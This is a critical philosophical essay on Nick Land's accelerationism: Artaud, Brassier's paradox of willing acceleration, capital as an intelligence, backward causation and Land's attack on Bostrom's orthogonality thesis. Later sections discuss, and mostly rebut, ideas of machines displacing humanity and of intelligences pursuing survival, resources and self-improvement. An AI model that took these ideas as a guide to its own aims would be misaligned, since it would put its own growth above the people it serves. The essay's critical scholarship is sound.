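Artaud is the only patient Land quotes in his own words. He spent almost nine years in asylums, where doctors gave him electric shocks, and after his release in 1946 he wrote most of the texts that Land uses. Land repeats his charge that "a tainted society has invented psychiatry" to protect itself from people who see too clearly. Artaud had good reason to be angry, and his testimony deserves consideration, but Land treats it as established fact.

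Land also quotes the psychiatrist Andras Angyal, who described schizophrenic thinking as a difficulty in "apprehending and constructing" the frameworks that hold thoughts together. Land grants that Artaud fits this description, at least "from the perspective of human security", but he regards the difficulty as a way out.

Land finds a way out of the human subject in the body without organs. Artaud wants to put man back on the autopsy table and remake his anatomy, scraping away God and, with God, the organs. For Land, the organs stand for every fixed function, including that of being a person. He calls the resulting freedom "exo-personal", meaning that it belongs to nobody.

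Artaud fits awkwardly with Land's argument because he seems to have wanted to escape the automatism that Land recommends. The man Artaud describes is still a "him", who has been delivered "from all his automatisms" into freedom. In "Machinic Desire", Land writes approvingly that the machinic unconscious "diffuses all law into automatism".

Land also broadens Artaud's 1947 attack on American industry. Artaud describes a country bent on replacing nature "wherever it can be replaced", and ready to fight wars for its factories against all "concurrences". In French, *concurrence* ordinarily means commercial competition, so Artaud was probably thinking of rival producers. Land, perhaps as a pun, defines nature as "the space of concurrence, or unplanned synthesis". This definition helps him turn a complaint about factories and wars into an objection to organisation as such, which covers both the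 factory and the organism because each puts parts to work for a whole.

Near the end of the essay, Land quotes a poem in which "the later is what precedes" and sets it beside his claim that schizophrenics "are infiltrated from the future". The poem illustrates his idea but isn't evidence that later events can cause earlier ones.

### Can anyone will acceleration?

Brassier gave his 2010 talk at a symposium on accelerationism, roughly the view that people should push capitalism's upheavals further instead of resisting them. The event notice, Goldsmiths' *CCS: Accelerationism* (2010), describes *Fanged Noumena* as forthcoming, so Brassier helped write the standard defence of Land at about the time he made the best-known objection.

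The objection starts from Land's test of good practice. In the extracts that Overy gives, Brassier argues that this test is no longer truth but whether a practice "accentuates or intensifies primary production" or holds it back. Someone who accepts this should always intensify, but the process being intensified dissolves selves, so at some point nobody is left to carry on the practice. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* quotes the question that Brassier draws from this: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Brassier also asks how anyone could affirm what takes away the power to affirm anything.

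The same problem arises for experience. Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, explains that death attracts Land because any thought about reality is still a human being's thought, so only the end of thought would get past the human point of view. But nobody would be there to experience it. Brassier objects that matter, or death, cannot be translated into felt intensity, so a practitioner cannot feel whether she is getting closer to it. Fisher, in *Practical Eliminativism*, similarly describes Land's project as an "impossible quest" to have experiences from a position where no experience is possible.

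I don't think the paradox is a strict contradiction. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic wills that she will be unable to will anything for the next two hours. But she has a reason, because she wants to wake up without her appendix, and her consent affects what the surgeon does. In Land's account, by contrast, nobody is left who could weigh reasons, and if nobody steers the process, consent changes nothing. If human effort does speed up the process, then people steer it a little.

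The essay rejects the human subject inconsistently. On page 297 Land writes that "we are already doing it, regardless of what we think", but on page 305 he asks of the schizophrenic flows, "How do we spread them?", which assumes that people have a choice.

Mackay and Brassier admit that acceleration and intensification are among the most problematic ideas in Land's work, and that he can sound like a romantic who wants to "go beyond". They reply that he "had always disavowed voluntarism", the belief that acts of will drive change, and quote his remark that poetry is "invasion and not expression". On their reading, Land is pointing to a tendency that runs through organised systems without sharing their need to survive, rather than ordering anybody to break the rules.

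Land's writing then belongs to the process it describes. Mackay and Brassier compare it to hype, which helps bring about the future it promotes. If a magazine names a run-down district as the next fashionable place to live, readers may buy houses there and make it fashionable, whatever the journalist wanted. A text can have this effect without a sovereign author or a reader who has decided to obey it.

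This is a good answer to the charge that Land secretly relies on free will, but hype doesn't give anyone a reason to act. The magazine may raise house prices without showing that anyone ought to move. It may also provoke the neighbours into blocking new building, just as an essay about the end of humanity may frighten people into supporting more regulation. Mackay and Brassier themselves call it "a matter of participating in such a way" as to keep accelerating the process, which sounds like advice again. Le takes Land to be advising people to strive for their own extinction.

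Overy suspects that Brassier's real worry is political, since a movement concerned only with speed can end up serving anyone. He replies that Land does have a goal, the growth of intelligence, and that the remaining choice is whether to resist change or accept it. But a goal provides a standard for judgment, and the subject was supposed to be unable to choose. Brassier's motives don't affect the paradox.

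Brassier's remedy is to defend reason's independence. After Nature's *Brassier and speculative idealism* (2012) reproduces his remarks from the same event, in which he calls rationality "something that allows you to intervene, to cut, in the continuity". He thinks merging thought with matter leads to an "impotent short-circuit". This gives a reason to want agency, but it doesn't prove that anyone is able to intervene.

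By 2017 Land had a formulation that avoids much of this trouble. He writes that accelerationism predicts "that you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently". Events may move faster than people can deliberate. That could be true of some processes and false of others, and it does not require that nobody was ever capable of steering.

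## How does the essay lead to Land's picture of capital as an intelligence?

Land's best-known idea today is that capitalism is an artificial intelligence, but he hadn't reached it in "Circuitries". Capital is a fairly small part of the essay, and Land is often rude about it. He made capital central a year later, in "Machinic Desire", when he added a theory of markets to his account of feedback.

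### Capital in the essay

Land calls capital "underdeveloped schizophrenia" (p. 313), meaning that it is a held-back form of a larger process, unrestricted desiring-production. For example, a firm can try almost any product, but only if it makes money.

Land is harsher on the corporation, which he calls "a despotic socio-corpuscle" (p. 312), a small body that runs labour by command and crushes "synergic experimentation". A chemist at a dye company who notices a strange reaction, for example, will probably have to go back to making dyes. Land is no kinder to owners, whom he compares to aphids that think they make everything happen while they follow a program they cannot read (p. 314).

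Land objects to command, whether from a manager or a ministry, not to markets. He dismisses the Marxist-Leninist case against markets as exhausted. So he could later promote markets without taking back what he had said about corporations.

The essay describes matter, rather than capital, becoming intelligent. On page 317, economics, scientific method, evolutionary theory and AI come together, and the result is "terrestrial matter programming its own intelligence". Capital helps to start this process, but a reader could accept the passage and still expect capital to disappear once machines can develop without it. Land still left this possibility open in "CyberGothic" (1998), where he writes that "capital's true terminator grows more cunning".

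### What "Machinic Desire" adds

In "Machinic Desire", Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" (p. 338). This space has to build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", the enemy being human society and its defences. Land here treats capital's history as the arrival of the intelligence itself, whereas in "Circuitries" it only triggered that arrival.

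Land also locates the intelligence in markets, which he describes on page 340 as part of the infrastructure of production, "its immanent intelligence". The price system is the obvious example. Suppose a flood closes a tin mine. The price of tin rises, canners switch to aluminium, and somebody reopens an old mine, although few of them have heard about the flood. The economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to make this point in 1945. Land doesn't cite Hayek in "Machinic Desire", but in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, a recent interview with the philosopher Vincent Lê, he says that for general outlook "Hayek is the guy".

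A market can solve problems that nobody in it could solve alone, so there is some reason to call it intelligent in a limited sense. Prices respond to what people can pay, which is why grain can leave a district during a famine. Nothing in the tin example suggests that the market wants anything, let alone that it is at war with humanity.

To describe the takeover, Land borrows a theory about the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. DNA seems too complex to have formed without evolution, yet evolution seems to need something like DNA. Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals came first, copying themselves with small variations. Some came to produce carbon molecules, which gradually took over the copying until they no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines are now taking over from biological life in the same way.

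Land casts capital as the means by which this happens. People build machines because machines are profitable, and the machines take over one function after another. This makes the phrase about the enemy's resources fairly clear. It doesn't support the word "invasion", because the carbon molecules in Cairns-Smith's account didn't come from the future, and his main point was that they could take over from the clay without anyone intending it.

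"Machinic Desire" also contains a political programme that "Circuitries" lacks. Land argues that if markets do the thinking for production, removing them from the economy is like removing a worker's cortex to cure false consciousness. He concludes that revolution must move away from socialist regulation and towards "ever more uninhibited marketization". The analogy assumes that only markets can do this thinking, but firms do a good deal of their planning internally, through the command relations that Land had complained about the year before.

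In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, The Dangerous Maybe reads Land as claiming that capitalism is the process by which artificial superintelligence becomes actual. This is easier to defend than the claim that capital already thinks, because an economy could produce a superintelligence without having a mind of its own.

### How the future is supposed to act on the present

The two texts share the idea of a circuit through which the future affects the present. In "Circuitries" Land writes of "an infection by the future" and of an "inverted but ateleological causality", which seems to mean that influence runs backwards in time without anyone having set a goal. He says that negative feedback is a loop in time, whereas positive feedback "loops time 'itself'".

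Taken literally, this is backward causation, in which a machine built in 2050 causes something to happen in 1992. Ordinary feedback runs forward in time. The howl from a loudspeaker reaches the microphone a moment after it leaves the speaker. So Land cannot derive backward causation from cybernetics, however strong the feedback.

A more ordinary possibility is that the future seems to shape the present because people act on their expectations. A company borrows against the chips it hopes to sell in five years and builds a factory. The factory makes chips cheaper, more people find uses for them, and the market the company expected appears. The imagined future helped to bring itself about, but the cause was a belief people already held, and such beliefs can be false. In the 1840s British investors put fortunes into railways whose promised profits mostly never came, so the hope of profit, rather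 than the future profits themselves, must have caused the track to be laid.

"Machinic Desire" supports this reading. Land describes money moving away from metal and towards credit, and says that prices introduce the future "as an abstract magnitude". Fiction can work like credit, and so can Land's own essays. According to Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint". Andreessen's manifesto, which Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes, calls for keeping "the techno-capital upward spiral" going forever. If Land's readers fund the machines he foretold, the future he described has affected the present through their investments.

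Land may instead only be describing where a process tends to go. The end point would then help explain the process without causing it. This fits his use of "virtual", a term he takes from Deleuze for what is real without being actual. Water at 99 degrees, for example, is close to boiling but isn't boiling yet. In "CyberGothic" he writes that the virtual future is not a later point in linear time but "the abstract motor of the actual". On this reading the tendency exists now, so nothing has to travel back in time, but "invasion" is then just a vivid word for a trend.

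Land's wording mostly suggests backward causation, while his examples support only expectations and tendencies. He might reject the choice between these readings, because he also holds that the circuits produce time. Kant thought that time belongs to how human beings experience things. If so, whatever produces human minds need not obey the order in which those minds arrange events. The argument is serious, but it doesn't show that an artificial intelligence in particular lies outside human time. The idea of an invasion "from the future" also depends on the distinction between earlier and later, which the argument puts in doubt.

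In recent years Land has insisted on the literal version. When Sobchak asked him about the "Lemurs", beings that haunt the living in the writings of his 1990s Warwick research group, Land replied, "They're not metaphors," and accepted the description "time-traveling AIs from the future". Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* connects this idea with the *Terminator* films, in which a future machine sends agents back to secure its existence.

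Land gives Sobchak two pieces of evidence. One is that much of his writing "feels like it came from the future". The other is a story about graduate students who invented a religion, performed its rituals together and began to notice unsettling coincidences. The story illustrates what expectation can do to people better than it illustrates messages from outside time.

### Capital takes over the theory

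"Meltdown" (1994) opens with a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth, beginning with Renaissance trade and navigation. Land lists dates at which history speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, falling from 256 years to 1. Such a series adds up to twice its first gap, so the first two dates are enough to put the end at 1500 + 512 = 2012. Land doesn't say what happened in each year, so the series illustrates acceleration more than it measures it.

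The more important change in "Meltdown" is in how Land uses "underdevelopment". In "Circuitries", capital was an underdeveloped form of something else. In "Meltdown", capital itself develops and people hold it back. Land writes that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", and he calls man "a problem, drag".

In 1992, Land used "schizophrenia" to name everything that capital had to suppress in order to survive. His "Critique of Transcendental Miserablism" (2007) has no equivalent, and it treats nothing as larger than capital. Land writes there that capitalism "has no external limit" and has used up biological intelligence to create "a new plane of intelligence". He also thinks capitalism will supply whatever anybody wants more reliably than any rival, so desire no longer lies outside it.

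Land's "Teleoplexy" (2014) is a more sober attempt at the same theory. The title is his word for a process whose purpose is its own intensification. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* quotes the line "Acceleration is techonomic time", in which "techonomic" joins technology to economics. The commentary also connects the word with Nomic, a game in which the players' moves change the rules. On that reading, the word would recall the best idea in "Circuitries", the long-range runaway process that redesigns itself as it grows. Three years later, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land calls mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master".

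This picture developed less smoothly than a list of Land's texts suggests. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, notes that Land has described his early writing as belonging to "another life", under the influence of amphetamine. Rios thinks the main difference between the periods is what arrives from the future. Tuomas traces the idea of capital as an alien intelligence further back, to Land's early work on Kant and desire. Both can be right, since Land may have begun with an idea of impersonal thought and later identified capital as what does the thinking.

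### Can an intelligence have any goal?

Land's picture of capital as an intelligence that grows in order to grow raises the question of whether other intelligences would do the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Land attacked this view in blog posts, the best known of which is "Against Orthogonality" (2013).

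Land and his opponents agree that a machine, whatever its goal, will usually do better if it survives, gathers resources and becomes more capable. Land goes further and claims that these means are the only real purposes, because everything that living things value began as a means to survival or growth. He adds that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will beat one devoted to making paperclips.

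In the interview, Lê explains the economic side of the argument. Competition forces producers to invest most of their profits in better means of production, so improving those means becomes the goal. Land agrees "to a massive extent".

But a means can be useful for every goal without replacing any of them. Greater intelligence would help a chess program win without giving it a reason to abandon that goal. Competition may eliminate machines that use resources on goals that don't help them survive, but only while they have competitors. A machine that had already defeated its rivals could still devote itself to making paperclips. Even if Land is right about which minds would survive in a crowded market, that doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which minds are possible.

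In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects that Land turns selection into a theory of justification, in which whatever survives deserves to survive. Negarestani points out that what survives depends on the environment, which people can partly build, and on whether the competing units are firms, parts of firms or whole alliances. Selection can favour cooperation as easily as combat. Different machines survive in a market with patents and safety inspections than in one without them, and human choices help determine the outcome in both.

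The dispute matters in practice because Land agrees with Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous". If capital is itself the artificial intelligence, restraining one restrains the other. The analogy is much weaker if capital only builds the machines, because people can support market competition and still want safety checks, as they do with airlines.

### Does capital still deliver the new?

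In 2013 the political theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism. They argued that Land had confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism may move quickly, but only within fixed limits, and it had lately produced slightly better consumer gadgets instead of space travel or a shorter working week. This criticism is awkward for Land because, by his own distinction of 1992, a system that turns over the same kinds of product ever faster has not redesigned itself.

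Land had mocked a similar complaint in 2007, granting bored critics their "inalienable right to be bored". In 2017 he replied to the manifesto directly, calling its distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial" and arguing that anything which consistently feeds acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes the claim that capital innovates true by definition, because whatever drives innovation counts as capital. The American military paid for the computer network that grew into the internet, and on Land's account that money was capital too, since it fed acceleration.

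Land's forecast about AI has held up better than his definition. In "Circuitries" he wrote that it might be "a few decades" before artificial intelligences surpassed biological ones. Within twenty-five years, programs had beaten the world chess champion and one of the best Go players. In 2025 Land told Sobchak that even cautious people were talking about artificial general intelligence, which would match people in all areas, arriving by around 2027. In late 2026 AI models can do much of a skilled programmer's work, but they don't yet surpass people at everything. It was still a good forecast for 1992, but it isn't evidence that capital is an agent. Moravec, who didn't suppose that anything was invading, had made a similar forecast in 1988 from the growth of computing power.

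In his writings of the later 1990s, Land treats all organised matter as a kind of prison, from the Earth's crust, which closed over a molten core, to cells and human bodies. His editors, Mackay and Brassier, ask on what grounds capitalism "uniquely among terrestrial phenomena" could unlock this prison. Capital consists of firms, contracts, cables and warehouses, which are also organised. Mackay and Brassier also describe Land's faith in capitalism's endless capacity for innovation as "empirically unfalsifiable".

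Land gives his best answer in the conversation with Lê, though he isn't replying to his editors. He calls capitalism an "anomalous breakout phenomenon" that began when societies failed to contain it. The city states of northern Italy could not agree, so a military engineer whom one city turned away could sell his invention to its rival. Imperial China, by contrast, was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening". On this account, capital escapes wherever the people who might stop it cannot coordinate, and not because it is made of anything special.

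This is a much better theory than the one in the 2007 essay, because historians could check it. It also makes capital's victory uncertain, since rulers who managed to coordinate could contain it again. Land accepts this, and says that a China without rivals would probably build a new system of containment. He also says that for years he feared Western politics was destroying capitalism, but the arrival of large language models has made him think this despair was "a bit overstated".

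Yet in the same conversation Land says that "capitalism has already taken the future and is flowing back to us". He compares the tension to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything but believers must still act as though they could fail, and he takes providence to be the stronger side. Calvinists took God's sovereignty for granted, but Land would need an independent reason to believe in capital's, and his own history of the Italian cities suggests that a few treaties might have prevented it.
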